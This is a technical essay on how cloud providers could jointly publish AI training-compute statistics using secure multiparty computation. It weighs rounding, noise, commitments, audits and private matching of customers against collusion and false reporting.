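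The newcomers would help more against a large coalition. If A, B, C and D pooled their figures, they would learn only that E and the ten new firms had trained a combined 15 units. To protect A from B, the group would need another member that did a large and hard-to-predict amount of training. Meta might qualify if the statistic covered in-house training, since Meta has many chips and no cloud sales from which rivals could estimate their use.

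Rounding hides the exact total. If the providers publish it to the nearest 20 units, a published figure of 100 could stand for anything from 90 to 110. B's estimate of A widens from 40 plus or minus 3 to 40 plus or minus 13, and a coalition of all four rivals can only place A between 30 and 50. But the public could also miss growth of almost 20% from one quarter to the next. The Office for National Statistics' *Overview of statistical disclosure control* describes this as a general problem, because methods that protect confidentiality make data less useful and the office has to balance the two. The office has used rounding with a minimum threshold for British census results.

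Someone also has to do the rounding. In the protocol by Becher and colleagues, the service provider learns the result first and can round it before passing it on to the companies. With plain additive sharing, anyone who sees the three servers' announced sums can add them and get exactly 100. To prevent this, the servers would have to either round the total themselves while it stays hidden, or send their sums privately to one recipient, whom the providers would trust to round the total and keep the exact value secret.

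Delaying the total doesn't stop rivals from working out A's figure, but it makes that figure less useful to them. A rival that learns it a year later can't use it to judge whether A has spare chips today, and A's customer may already have released the model it was training. The providers should wait before they submit their figures, because a total that already exists could leak during the delay. Delay would also make the total less useful to forecasters and governments. If the industry's compute tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, a total published a year late would be about a third of the current one.

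### Publishing only whether the total passed a threshold

The providers could publish even less by having the servers use one secure comparison to announce only whether the total exceeded a threshold, such as 80 units, while keeping the total itself hidden. If B, C, D and E pooled their figures and got 60 units, a yes would tell them that A's figure was above 20. This might be enough for a government that wanted to know when the industry reached a certain scale, but it would be of little use for following a trend.

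But this gives colluding firms a reason to lie that they don't have with a plain sum. Suppose A's four rivals want to know whether A trained more than 35 units. If they submit figures that add up to 45 instead of 60, the total exceeds 80 only if A's figure is above 35, so they can learn this from the published answer. In the example A trained 40, so the false total is 85. The published answer is yes, as it would have been with honest figures, so nobody would notice anything odd. Next quarter the coalition could submit different figures to test another value. Rounding has a similar weakness, because a coalition can move the total close to the point where it rounds up.

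The threshold therefore protects the providers best when somebody verifies their inputs, or at least when a false submission carries a serious risk.

### Random noise

Adding random noise to the total can give a privacy guarantee that holds however many firms collude and however much they already know. Differential privacy, which Bluemke and colleagues name as the main technique for output privacy, sets how much noise to add.

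The providers first agree on a contribution cap, the largest figure that any of them may submit. Suppose it is 50 units. Changing one provider's figure can then change the total by 50 at most. They also choose a privacy parameter, ε, where a smaller value means stronger privacy. The servers draw a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and becomes exponentially less likely further out, and add it to the total. Its spread depends on a scale b:

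b = cap / ε = 50 / 1 = 50

The probability density of a noise value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). With b = 50, changing one provider's figure by 50 makes any published result at most e^(50/50), or about 2.7, times more or less likely. Even if all of A's rivals colluded, the result would fit many possible figures for A almost equally well.

The guarantee makes the statistic useless for such a small group. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 × b, here about 71, while the true total is 100. The published figure would be off by more than 50 units in over a third of quarters, and it would be negative in about 7% of them.

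A larger ε reduces the noise but weakens the protection. To reduce the standard deviation to 5 units, the providers would need an ε of about 14. A change in one provider's figure could then make some results more than a million times as likely, which leaves almost no protection. The providers could instead lower the cap to 20, which reduces the standard deviation to about 28. But A and B would have to submit 20 units each instead of 40 and 30, and the total before noise would be 70.

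Noise works much better in large groups, because the amount needed depends on the cap and not on the number of contributors. If 100 providers trained 20 units each, the total would be 2,000, and the same noise, with a standard deviation of 71, would be less than 4% of it.

Repeated releases leak more information because the ε values of successive noisy totals add up. For exact totals, Baccarini and colleagues show that releasing a second result for the same quarter without one provider reveals that provider's figure completely.

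The operators must also generate the noise jointly. If one operator generated it alone, that operator could subtract the noise from the published result and recover the true total.

For five hyperscalers, coarse rounding with a delay seems the most practical choice. It has no formal guarantee, but it leaves a usable figure and makes estimates of the largest firm much less precise and less timely. The providers would have to accept that a coalition could still learn roughly what A trained.

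### What firms would gain from pooling their figures

A rival's figure is commercially valuable, and shared knowledge of everyone's capacity could also help firms coordinate in the market. But pooling seems to have a drawback, because a firm has to give its partners its own figure. B might want to know A's figure but not want C, D and E to know that B trained 30 units.

The firms could use MPC themselves to avoid revealing their individual figures to one another. B, C, D and E could run a private sum, learn that their total is 60, and subtract it from the published 100. All four would then know that A had trained 40 units. This requires no more technical skill than the official computation.

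The colluding firms would still have to trust one another to enter true figures. If C entered 25 in the private sum instead of its real 15, the others would get 70 and conclude that A had trained only 30. C could subtract the extra 10 and still learn A's true figure. Colluders can try to deter such lies with a secret agreement that punishes any member who breaks it. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) describes one, called a "Colluder's contract", for cloud servers that conspire to return false results. Such an agreement would be harder to enforce here, because A's true figure remains secret and the partners might never find out that C had lied.

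Two firms can collude more easily than four. If B and C share their figures with each other and can estimate D's and E's figures to within 10%, they can work out A's figure from the total to within 1.5 units. They have little reason to risk bringing in D and E to get an exact answer.

### Penalties for conduct that leaves no trace

The Boston researchers' idea of a non-collusion agreement could cover contributors as well as server operators, with a fine for any provider that shared its figure. Whether the fine would deter anyone depends on the chance of being caught. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, analyse groups that jointly hold a secret key and might sell access to the data it protects. If the group cares only about its average profit, a penalty deters the sale only if

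probability of detection × fine ≥ gain from the leak

For example, a fine of $500,000 with a 40% chance of detection deters any leak worth up to $200,000. With a 1% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $20 million to have the same effect.

A leak that brings in money every round requires a larger penalty. Lin and colleagues calculate that a stolen key worth $50,000 in every future round has a present value of $1 million if each round's gain counts for 5% less than the one before. They recommend changing the keys so that a leak exposes only one round. Server operators can do this by using new shares and keys each quarter. They should also delete the old shares, because the providers' figures are still confidential after the total is published, and a later leak of the shares could expose those figures.

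New keys would not stop contributors from telling one another their figures. Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and that the culprits are then excluded, but they acknowledge that a group able to continue in secret would profit in every later round, even with new keys. Contributors who pool their figures can continue in secret because they don't steal a key or alter a message, and the protocol runs exactly as it would if they were honest. If the secret exchange were worth $50,000 a quarter and had a 1% chance of ever being discovered, the same formula would require a fine of $100 million.

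The best hope of detecting collusion is that a participant reports it. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* proposes a "Traitor's contract", which spares one colluder from punishment if it reports the others. For cloud providers, the informant would need evidence, such as emails or the records of a private computation. It could also tell the operators what it believed A's figure to be. If they had kept their shares, they could check this without revealing A's figure. But a firm could make a false accusation just to test a guess. A correct figure wouldn't prove collusion either, because B might have worked it out alone from the published total and good market research.

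Penalties are therefore more likely to deter a four-firm scheme, which needs software, engineers and regular contact, than a conversation between two executives. But two firms can learn nearly as much as four, as the example of B and C shows.

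## Whether the reported figures are true

A provider can mislead its rivals and the public on its own by entering a false number. Suppose A reports 20 units of training instead of 40. The servers add 20, 30, 15, 10 and 5 and publish 80. Everyone else believes this is the industry total, but A can add back the 20 units it left out, so only A knows that the true total is 100.

Malicious security doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that the total is the sum of the numbers the providers entered, and A entered 20. *SoK* (2025), a survey of MPC protocols, explains that protocols with this kind of security force each party to prove that it behaves as an honest party would. But an honest provider that had trained 20 units would behave exactly as A does. Even the ideal trusted party would accept the false figure. *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* (2018) calls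 this input substitution and describes it as the only attack the ideal model allows. The attacker must choose its false input without knowing the honest ones, so A could not pick a number that brings the total to exactly 90.

The lie also hides A's size. With the true total and a good estimate of the three smaller firms' figures, B could place A between 37 and 43 units. With the false total of 80, the same calculation gives 17 to 23. B may find that range implausible if it knows roughly how many chips A owns, but it can't prove that A lied.

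A provider might understate its figure to conceal a customer's next model, or to keep the industry total below the level at which a government plans to act. A provider lobbying for more electricity connections might overstate it. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* notes that self-interested parties can also refuse to take part. The other providers would notice a refusal at once, but a plausible false figure would look the same to them as a true one.

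### When honesty pays

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked which functions self-interested parties would compute honestly. In their model, each party holds one input and declares it, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre, which calculates the result and announces it to everyone. A function counts as honestly computable if no party can do better by lying when the others tell the truth.

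Whether the parties report true figures depends on what they want. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that each party wants to know the correct result and also wants the others not to know it, but that the first wish takes strict priority. Under this assumption, no party would risk its own knowledge of the result to mislead the others.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorems cover functions whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Majority voting passes the test, because a voter who lies cannot in general work out what the result would have been. Parity, which shows whether an even number of parties hold a 1, fails because a party that flips its input always flips the answer and can flip it back in private. They call functions like parity reversible. The theorems don't strictly apply to sums, but the analogy is close, because a false figure shifts a sum by an amount the liar knows.

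A function can also fail if one party's input can determine the answer by itself. Suppose the providers want to know only whether any of them hosted a run above 10^27 FLOP. A provider that hosted one already knows the answer is yes, so it can say no and perhaps mislead everyone else. A small payment for saying yes would solve this problem. A provider without such a run would not claim the payment falsely, because its false yes would make the answer yes whatever the others said, and it would learn nothing about them.

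If the inputs are independent, payments can't make parties report truthfully when the function is reversible. If the inputs are correlated, so that one party's input gives some indication of the others', Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that payments can do this for any reversible function. The centre rewards or charges each party according to how its declaration fits with the others'. Cloud figures probably are correlated, since a surge in demand affects several firms at once. But the average payment can be tiny only because the parties in the proof care more about even a small sum of money than about misleading their rivals. A provider that stood to gain $10 million from lying would need a much larger incentive.

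The median passes the test, under the same assumptions and with independent inputs. In the five-provider example, the median is C's figure, 15. If C reports 8 instead, the median becomes 10. C then knows only that the true median is between 10 and 15, because another provider's figure might also lie in that range. But the median is a poor substitute for the total. It reveals one provider's exact figure, requires secure comparisons, and stays at 15 even if A doubles its training.

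McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, add two more wishes a party may have, to keep its own input private and to learn the others' inputs. They find that no function passes if the parties care more about keeping the result from others than about knowing it themselves. If privacy comes before correctness, a function must also reveal nothing about anyone's input, which a sum of five figures can't do. Cloud providers may well put their own secrecy first. The largest also have the least to learn from an honest total, since A already knows 40 of the 100 units and E only 5.

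These models leave out fines, reputation and what governments do with the result. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (2025) considers parties affected by the decision that follows from their inputs. It uses a weaker standard, under which telling the truth gets closer to being the best choice as the number of iterations grows. This doesn't help with a quarterly sum, which is a single calculation.

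Lying defeats its own purpose if other providers do it too. Suppose B also halves its figure, to 15. The published total falls to 65, which A corrects to 85 and B to 80, and nobody knows that it should be 100. The providers therefore have a common interest in some outside check on all of them. *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis* (Kantarcioglu and Jiang, 2013) makes the general point that private computation cannot verify whether competing parties are truthful, so they need proper incentives to tell the truth.

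### Range proofs

The simplest safeguard excludes impossible numbers. Without it, A could enter 900 by mistake, or −30 to pull the total down. The Boston web page warned employers about suspicious entries, but a dishonest user could ignore the warning. A range proof is harder to evade. It is a zero-knowledge proof that convinces others a number is within the allowed range without revealing anything else about it.

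Suppose the providers have agreed on a cap of 50 units. A writes its 40 as the binary number 101000 and secret-shares each of the six digits. It then proves that every digit b satisfies

b × (b − 1) = 0

Modulo a prime such as 997, only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. A also proves that the digits, multiplied by 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the figure it submitted. The figure must therefore be between 0 and 63. To show that it is at most 50, A repeats the proof for 50 minus its figure. If A had entered 60, the difference would be −10, or 987 modulo 997, which six binary digits cannot represent.

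The range checks in DAP are proofs of this kind, and Geoghegan and Jones describe them as built into the shares. General-purpose systems can also check ranges, and *Senate* (2020), a platform for joint data analysis, suggests adding interval checks to a query. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) proposes a more efficient method. Protected hardware modules read the number and stop the calculation if it is out of range, but this again requires trusting an enclave.

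A range proof does not catch A's lie, because 20 and 40 are both within the allowed range. The group could narrow the range, for instance by requiring each figure to be within 30% of the previous quarter's. But this would also block honest reports when a provider wins or loses a very large customer, and a dishonest provider could still lower its figure gradually over several quarters. The servers would also need to check that the previous figure A uses is the one it submitted. *Senate* does not check whether a party's data are consistent from one query to the next.

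### Commitments that add up

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. A provider fixes its figure now and can reveal it later, but cannot change it in between. The scheme that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991 suits sums particularly well. The providers agree on a large prime p and two public numbers, g and h. A provider with figure x picks a random number r and publishes

C = gˣ × hʳ (mod p)

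As an example with small numbers, let p be 227, g be 4 and h be 9. Powers of 4 and 9 repeat every 113 steps modulo 227, so the group can calculate the exponents modulo 113.

| Provider | Figure x | Random number r | Commitment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 17 | 26 |
| B | 30 | 52 | 122 |
| C | 15 | 88 | 182 |
| D | 10 | 31 | 221 |
| E | 5 | 70 | 169 |
| Combined | 100 (sum) | 32 (sum modulo 113) | 209 (product modulo 227) |

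Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The product of the five commitments is therefore

4^(40+30+15+10+5) × 9^(17+52+88+31+70) = 4^100 × 9^32 = 209 (mod 227)

The product of the published commitments is a commitment to the total. The providers secret-share their random numbers along with their figures, and the servers announce the sum of the figures, 100, and the sum of the random numbers, 32. Anyone can then calculate 4^100 × 9^32 and compare the result with the product. If a server had changed the total to 110, the two would not match.

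A's commitment of 26 reveals nothing about its figure, because for every possible figure there is exactly one random number that gives 26. This is true however much computing power a rival has, so the commitments can stay public for years. The guarantee that A can't change its figure is weaker. In this tiny example, A could try all the possibilities and find a different figure and random number that also give 26. Real systems make such a search infeasible by using primes hundreds of digits long, or equivalent mathematics on elliptic curves. Someone who knew which power of g equals h could still open a commitment as any figure, so the group should derive g and h by a public procedure that ensures nobody knows that power.

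The commitment must also refer to the same number that went into the calculation. If A committed to 40 but gave the servers shares of 20, the final check would fail, but nobody would know who was at fault. A can prevent this by committing to each of its three shares separately. Each server checks its own share, and the product of the three commitments must equal A's commitment to the whole figure. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* addresses a similar problem with large files. There, the program that shares the data has to calculate the hash, or digital fingerprint, from exactly the bytes it shares, because a hash declared by the machine's owner is not sufficient.

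A can still commit to 20. It gains nothing from the commitment, but an auditor who later asks for its figure will know that it reported 20.

### Auditing one provider at a time

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) studies audits of machine-learning systems that run under MPC. It explains that an honest auditor needs commitments because a party might give the auditor different data from those it used originally. The paper's system issues a receipt that ties a later audit to the original data. The paper reports that the system's consistency check is up to 10,000 times faster than hashes and Pedersen-like commitments. That speed matters for large training datasets, but hardly for five quarterly numbers.

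For a compute total, a provider should commit to both its figure and the supporting records. It could publish a hash of the file that lists chips, hours, utilisation and method of calculation. After the total appears, the group draws one provider at random. If the group draws A, A shows its figure and random number to a confidential auditor, who checks them against the published 26. The auditor then compares the figure with A's billing records and machine logs, and tells the others only whether A passed.

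The draw has to come after the commitments, or providers could report honestly only when they expected an audit. Nobody should be able to predict or influence the draw, so the servers could generate it jointly at random. The auditor sees one provider's figure in the clear, which makes it a trusted collector on a smaller scale. Each provider could use a different audit firm, so that no firm saw all the figures.

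As with leaks, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain to deter lying. Here the chance of detection is the chance of an audit times the chance that the audit finds the lie.

If the auditor visits one provider in five and always detects a false figure, the penalty must exceed five times the gain to deter lying. A lie worth $10 million would require a penalty of more than $50 million, or more than $40 million if the provider also had to give up the gain when caught. Real auditors miss some false figures. If this one found only 60% of them, the chance of catching a lie would fall to 12%, and the penalty for a provider that kept the gain would have to exceed about $83 million.

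Repeated lies are easier to deter. A provider that lied for eight quarters in a row would have an 83% chance of being audited at least once. Its old commitments would still bind it, so the auditor could then open all eight and charge a penalty for each lie.

Automatic fines cannot replace the auditor, because evidence that an input is false has to come from outside the protocol. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) describes a scheme in which parties lose a deposit if they break an MPC protocol, but it leaves out false inputs because a payment scheme generally cannot detect them.

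If an auditor finds a lie, the group also has to decide what to publish. Correcting the total from 80 to 100 would reveal the size of the error, and publicly fining provider A would reveal who made it. A's rivals would then know that A had underreported its figure by exactly 20 units.

### Bills, logs and signed meters

Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already collect most of the data needed for compute accounting. Customers can hardly alter the billing records. But Heim and colleagues were mainly concerned with customers who evade the rules. When providers report their own totals, the provider itself might lie, and it controls both the billing system and the machine logs.

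For rented computation, the auditor can ask the customer for its copy of the invoice. A provider that falsified the invoice would then need the customer's help, or the invoice would not match the payment. The auditor can't make this check when a provider trains models for its own laboratory. Google, for example, could assign chips to its own researchers without invoicing anyone, so the auditor would have to rely on internal logs.

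Those logs are only as reliable as the people who can edit them. A signed usage meter could reduce that dependence. The chip, or a small secure processor beside it, would count operations and sign the count with a secret key, so that the provider could not change it unnoticed. Existing chips have performance counters, but the provider controls the software that reads them. Anyone who extracted the key could also forge the signature. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main weakness of a related idea, chips that prove their own location.

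The best-developed proposal for stronger hardware is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). It puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, in an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the provider declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. There has been little public progress since. Providers, auditors and customers would all have to trust the device's designers and manufacturers. The device would also need a way to distinguish training from other work.

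### Chip counts and electricity

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. Scher and Thiergart suggest visits to data centres, followed by cameras to check that the declared chips stay where they are. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the auditor could compare the count with the manufacturer's sales records. The auditor would have to trust the inspectors and be confident that the provider had declared all its sites.

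A chip count sets an upper limit on the training a provider can truthfully report. If A's chips could perform at most 60 units of training in a quarter, a report of 70 must be false. Understatement is harder to catch, because A can report 20 and claim that the remaining chips were idle or running finished models for customers. The auditor then has to examine the chip time that A says it did not spend on training.

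Electricity records can test part of that explanation. Chips draw far more power when working than when idle, so a large bill would contradict a claim that half of them were switched off. The power company's meter is also outside the provider's control, unless the provider generates its own electricity. But the meter's reading includes power used by cooling and ordinary servers, and it can't separate training from other work.

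More detailed measurements can sometimes make that distinction. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy using data from individual machines, and studies that achieved similar results from power measurements alone. These tests used relatively small and standardised workloads, and nobody was trying to deceive the software. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify workloads by power use if a determined government were trying to hide them. A commercial provider may have fewer resources, but it could still disguise its training. An error rate of 5% is also too high for a finding that leads to a $50 million fine.

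An auditor could check the work by re-running a random sample of it. If A had mislabelled 300 segments of training as customer use, and the auditor re-ran 1% of all segments, it would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one of them. Sampling reduces the computation needed, but someone still has to see the code and data. If the auditor owns the test machines, it can be sure which program it runs but may learn the customer's secrets. If A owns them, the secrets stay with A, but the auditor can check less. Scher and Thiergart propose using a data centre that both sides trust, but none yet exists for this purpose.

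Most of the 2026 research on ways around this conflict is meant for treaties that would let companies run AI models but not train them. One idea is to limit how much data and computation each job may use, since training needs far more of both than answering a user's question. Another is to prove the result of a computation in zero knowledge, which would hide the model. Such proofs still take vastly more computing power than the work they verify, although an auditor would need them only for a small sample. Neither method is ready to support a quarterly statistic.

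Auditors can also interview employees, since a large false figure would probably require several of them to know about it. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes effective for checking many kinds of claim. Neither needs new hardware, but employees who speak need protection.

### Honest disagreements about FLOP

Two truthful providers can measure the same work and report different numbers. In the example, 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider that assumed 30% would report 1.4 × 10^26, and one that assumed 40% would report 1.9 × 10^26. Even careful estimates can differ this much, since Heim and colleagues say that a run of only 10^26 FLOP requires the same chips.

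Reading the chips' counters avoids having to guess utilisation, but providers still need common rules for what to count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. This can add about a third to the operations the chips perform without making the training run any larger, as size is usually measured. Providers also need a rule for 8-bit operations, which chips perform faster than 16-bit ones, and for runs that fail halfway.

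The line between training and inference is unclear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is technically inference, but its purpose is training. If provider A counts that work as training and provider B does not, their figures could differ greatly even though neither is lying. A customer may know whether its work is training or inference when the provider doesn't, so the provider may have to ask.

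Random errors partly cancel in a total. If each of the five providers had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10% of its figure, the total of 100 would have an error of about 5 units. But if all five overestimated by 10%, for instance because they used upper limits as estimates, the errors would not cancel and the total would be 110. Readers could still follow the trend as long as this bias stayed the same. If B changed its method, however, and its figure fell from 30 to 24, the total would drop by 6 units with no change in the amount of training. A provider that changes its method should therefore calculate its figure for at least one quarter using both the old and new methods.

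The group needs written rules for all of this before the first audit, so that an auditor can check whether a provider followed them without having to decide the one true number of operations. The rules also need a tolerance for ordinary error, which gives dishonest providers some room. With a tolerance of 10%, A could report 36 instead of 40 every quarter and always pass. The auditor's best clue would be that A's figures are always below the measured value, since honest mistakes should fall on both sides of it over time.

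## Counting training runs split between providers

An auditor can compare a provider's figure with the provider's own records, but those records don't show what its customers do elsewhere. This doesn't affect the sum of training compute, which is the same whoever paid for the operations, but it can make a count of large training runs wrong. Suppose the count covers runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a customer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider and 5 × 10^25 at another for the same run. Neither provider reports the run, although it used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If a run instead uses more than 10^26 FLOP at each of two providers, both report it and it is counted twice.

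The table shows how much compute four customers use at providers A, B and C, in units of 10^25 FLOP. A run is large if it exceeds 10 of these units. For now, we assume that each customer trains only one model.

| Customer | At A | At B | At C | Sum | Large run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 | yes |
| X | 12 | 14 | 0 | 26 | yes |
| Y | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | no |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | no |

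If each provider counts its own large runs, A reports one, B reports one and C reports none. The published count of two is correct only because two errors cancel out. It leaves out W's run and counts X's twice.

Heim and colleagues compare deliberate splitting to "structuring" in finance, where people break up a payment to stay below a bank's reporting limit. They expect splitting to become harder as models grow. A customer hiding a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least ten providers to keep every part within the 10^26 threshold, and few companies can supply that much computation. Splitting is therefore most likely to hide runs just above the threshold. Double counting becomes more likely as runs grow, because a run of 10^27 FLOP shared between two providers can exceed the threshold at both.

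### Why hashed names are not enough

To correct the count, someone has to notice that W is on both A's list and B's. The providers could try to do this by replacing each name with its hash, exchanging the hashes, and looking for matches. The same name always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the name directly from the hash.

But anyone can guess a name, hash it and see whether the code appears on the list. Few companies can afford a large training run, so a rival could try all their names in less than a second. US Federal Trade Commission staff warned in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that hashes can still identify users, though companies often claim that hashing a phone number protects privacy because the code looks meaningless.

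The providers could add a secret word to each name before hashing it. This would stop outsiders from testing their guesses, but every provider would need to know the word, so each could still test guesses about its rivals' customers, which the hashing is meant to prevent.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection (PSI) solves the guessing problem. *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (Athur Raghuvir, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) defines PSI as letting two parties learn which items appear on both their lists and nothing else about the items.

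A common method raises numbers to secret powers. Suppose A and B work modulo 227, and a public hash function turns W's name into 9. A picks 5 as its secret power, and B picks 7.

1. A sends B 9⁵, which is 29 modulo 227.
2. B raises 29 to its own power and gets 29⁷ = 121.
3. B sends A 9⁷, which is 79, and A calculates 79⁵ = 121.

Both results equal 9³⁵, so they match whenever the two providers started from the same name. With much larger numbers, B can't test a guess about a name that only A has, because it doesn't know A's secret power.

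For a count of large runs, even the list of shared customers reveals too much. A would learn that W also buys from B, which would be useful to A's sales staff. A variant called circuit PSI avoids this. *PEPSI* (2023), a paper on matching lists of very different sizes, describes it as computing a function of the intersection instead of the intersection itself. An advertiser and a card company could use it to learn the total spent by people who saw an advertisement, without learning who they were.

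The servers need to group the rows of all the lists by customer and calculate one sum for each. An intersection would leave out customers that the count has to include. With five providers, it would contain only customers on all five lists, so it would omit W, which appears on two, and a customer whose only run is a large one at a single provider.

Lehmann, Mouchet and Sidorenko (2026) propose a protocol for a related task, a private join, in which many organisations let a recipient see their matched records and as little else as possible. They write that no earlier protocol did this directly and efficiently for more than two or three parties. But the recipient of the count should see no customer records. General-purpose MPC can keep the matches hidden. It is less efficient, but the providers' lists are short enough that this doesn't matter.

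### From customer lists to a count

The providers could send secret shares of their lists to three computing servers and let them do the matching:

1. The providers agree on one identifier for each customer, such as a company registration number.
2. Each provider lists its customers' identifiers and training compute. It adds dummy rows with random identifiers and zero FLOP until the list has an agreed length, so that nobody learns how many customers it has.
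3. It splits every identifier and amount into secret shares and sends one share of each to every server.
4. The servers combine the lists and sort them by identifier, without seeing the identifiers or the resulting order.
5. They compare each row's identifier with the one above it. If the two match, they add the sum so far to the amount in the new row.
6. They compare each customer's final sum with the threshold. This gives a hidden 1 for a large run and a hidden 0 otherwise.
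7. They add up these ones and zeros and reveal only the result.

For the addition in step 5, let xᵢ be the amount in row i, and let eᵢ be 1 if the row has the same identifier as the row above and 0 if it doesn't. The running sum is

tᵢ = xᵢ + eᵢ × tᵢ₋₁

Only the last row for each customer holds the full sum, so the servers ignore the threshold result in all the others. The example gives the following values, which nobody would see in a real computation:

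| Customer | Amount x | Same as row above (e) | Running sum t | Last row for customer | Adds to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 0 | 6 | no | 0 |
| W | 5 | 1 | 11 | yes | 1 |
| X | 12 | 0 | 12 | no | 0 |
| X | 14 | 1 | 26 | yes | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 0 | 8 | yes | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 0 | 4 | no | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 7 | yes | 0 |

The count is again two, but this time the servers have included W and counted X once.

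Secure comparisons are slower than additions, but five lists of 20 rows make only 100 rows, so comparing every pair would take only 4,950 comparisons. Sorting matters for longer lists. According to *Secure and Scalable Circuit-based Protocol for Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2023), sorting reduces the comparisons needed for two lists of n items from the order of n² to the order of n log n. For lists of a million items, that means tens of millions of comparisons instead of about a trillion.

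### Linking students and taxpayers in Estonia

In the Estonian study of working students, servers matched 623,361 education records with 10,495,760 tax records, far larger lists than these (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016, *Students and Taxes*). To group the records by person, the three servers shuffled the rows, jointly encrypted each personal code and then revealed the encrypted codes. Rows with equal encrypted codes belonged to the same person. Unlike a plain hash, this encryption prevented anyone without the key from testing a guess at a personal code.

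Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes, or about 16 days. Joining the two databases took only 4 hours and 15 minutes of this. The servers spent most of the rest adding up monthly incomes and aligning them with each student's years of study. *Sharemind*, Siim's presentation on the software, reports that the developers later cut the processing time in their laboratory from 345 hours to 5, mainly by running more steps in parallel.

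Under the conventional alternative, the Tax Board removed any group of fewer than three people. Bogdanov's *Smarter decisions with no privacy breaches* reports that this excluded 54% of master's students and 78% of doctoral students in a 2014 trial. A similar rule would be useless for cloud customers, since almost every group would consist of one developer at one, two or three providers.

The study also took a shortcut that cloud providers should avoid. The Ministry of Education sent the Tax Board a list of the students' personal codes outside the MPC system, so that the servers would not have to handle the whole population's tax records. Bogdanov and colleagues say that MPC could have made this selection too, but that the study was already difficult enough. If cloud providers exchanged customer lists in the same way, they would reveal information that the protocol is meant to hide.

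Mistakes wasted days of computing because nobody could look at the data. One script treated missing income as unknown instead of zero, so most students seemed to have no income. Correcting this took six days of computing, and then the analyst accidentally ran the old script and wasted another eight. Later, the analyst assigned the wrong codes to the study status categories, but the resulting charts looked plausible. The statisticians noticed too late to redo them all before the servers went offline. A similar error could go unnoticed in a count of training runs. If B entered the wrong identifier for W, the servers would count W as two customers with 6 and 5 units, and the published count would be one instead of two.

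### Comparing VAT invoices

A second Estonian project was closer to the cloud problem because it added up amounts that different companies had reported and compared the sums without revealing them. Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year to value-added tax (VAT) evasion, and in 2013 its parliament passed a law requiring companies to declare their invoices. The president blocked the law, partly because it would have created a database of almost all the country's business secrets. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, describes a prototype meant to do the same checks without such a database.

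Companies would send secret shares of their invoices to three servers. For each pair of trading partners, identified by their registry codes, the servers would separately total the seller's declared sales to the buyer and the buyer's declared purchases from the seller. If the purchases were higher, the servers would mark the buyer as a risk. The tax authority would see only the risk scores and could then request the records of suspicious companies.

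The developers tested the prototype on invented data for up to 2,000 companies. They estimated that it could process a real month, with 80,000 companies and 50 million transactions, in ten days on hardware costing about €20,000. The Tax Board already processed its VAT returns in three days. Siim reports that in a later test in Amazon's cloud, the servers handled 80,000 companies and 100 million transactions in about 2 hours 48 minutes within one region, and in 5 hours 5 minutes across two European regions.

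The Tax Board never adopted the prototype. Its analysts wanted to keep their fraud-detection methods secret, but every server operator has to know which calculation it is running. The president did not block a revised law, and the Board then built an unencrypted system. Cloud providers would not need to keep the calculation secret, because they would publish the rules for the count anyway.

The fast version's developers let the servers see how many partners each company had, assuming that nobody could identify a company from that number. This is plausible with 80,000 companies, but it would be unsafe for cloud providers with only a dozen AI developers as customers. A customer with three providers might well be OpenAI, which rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The education study also revealed the size of each group. The sorting method above hides group sizes but requires more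 comparisons.

### Deciding who the customer is

Estonia gives every company a registry code, so the VAT prototype had a ready-made identifier. Cloud customers come from many countries and may rent through several companies. If W signs with A directly but with B through a subsidiary, the codes differ and the servers won't match them.

The providers could trace each account to its ultimate owner and use the owner's code. Banks do something similar for high-risk clients, and Heim and colleagues note that these checks can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. Providers could realistically do this for the few customers that rent enough chips for a large run. But the group would need a rule for joint ventures, and a conglomerate whose car maker and AI laboratory train separate models would appear as one customer.

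Another option is to match on several identifiers, such as a tax number, a bank account and a web domain. *Delegated Multi-key Private Matching for Compute* (Buddhavarapu, Case and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol from Meta that does this to find more matches. It could link a parent to its subsidiary if both used the same bank account, but it could also link two unrelated customers that paid through the same agent.

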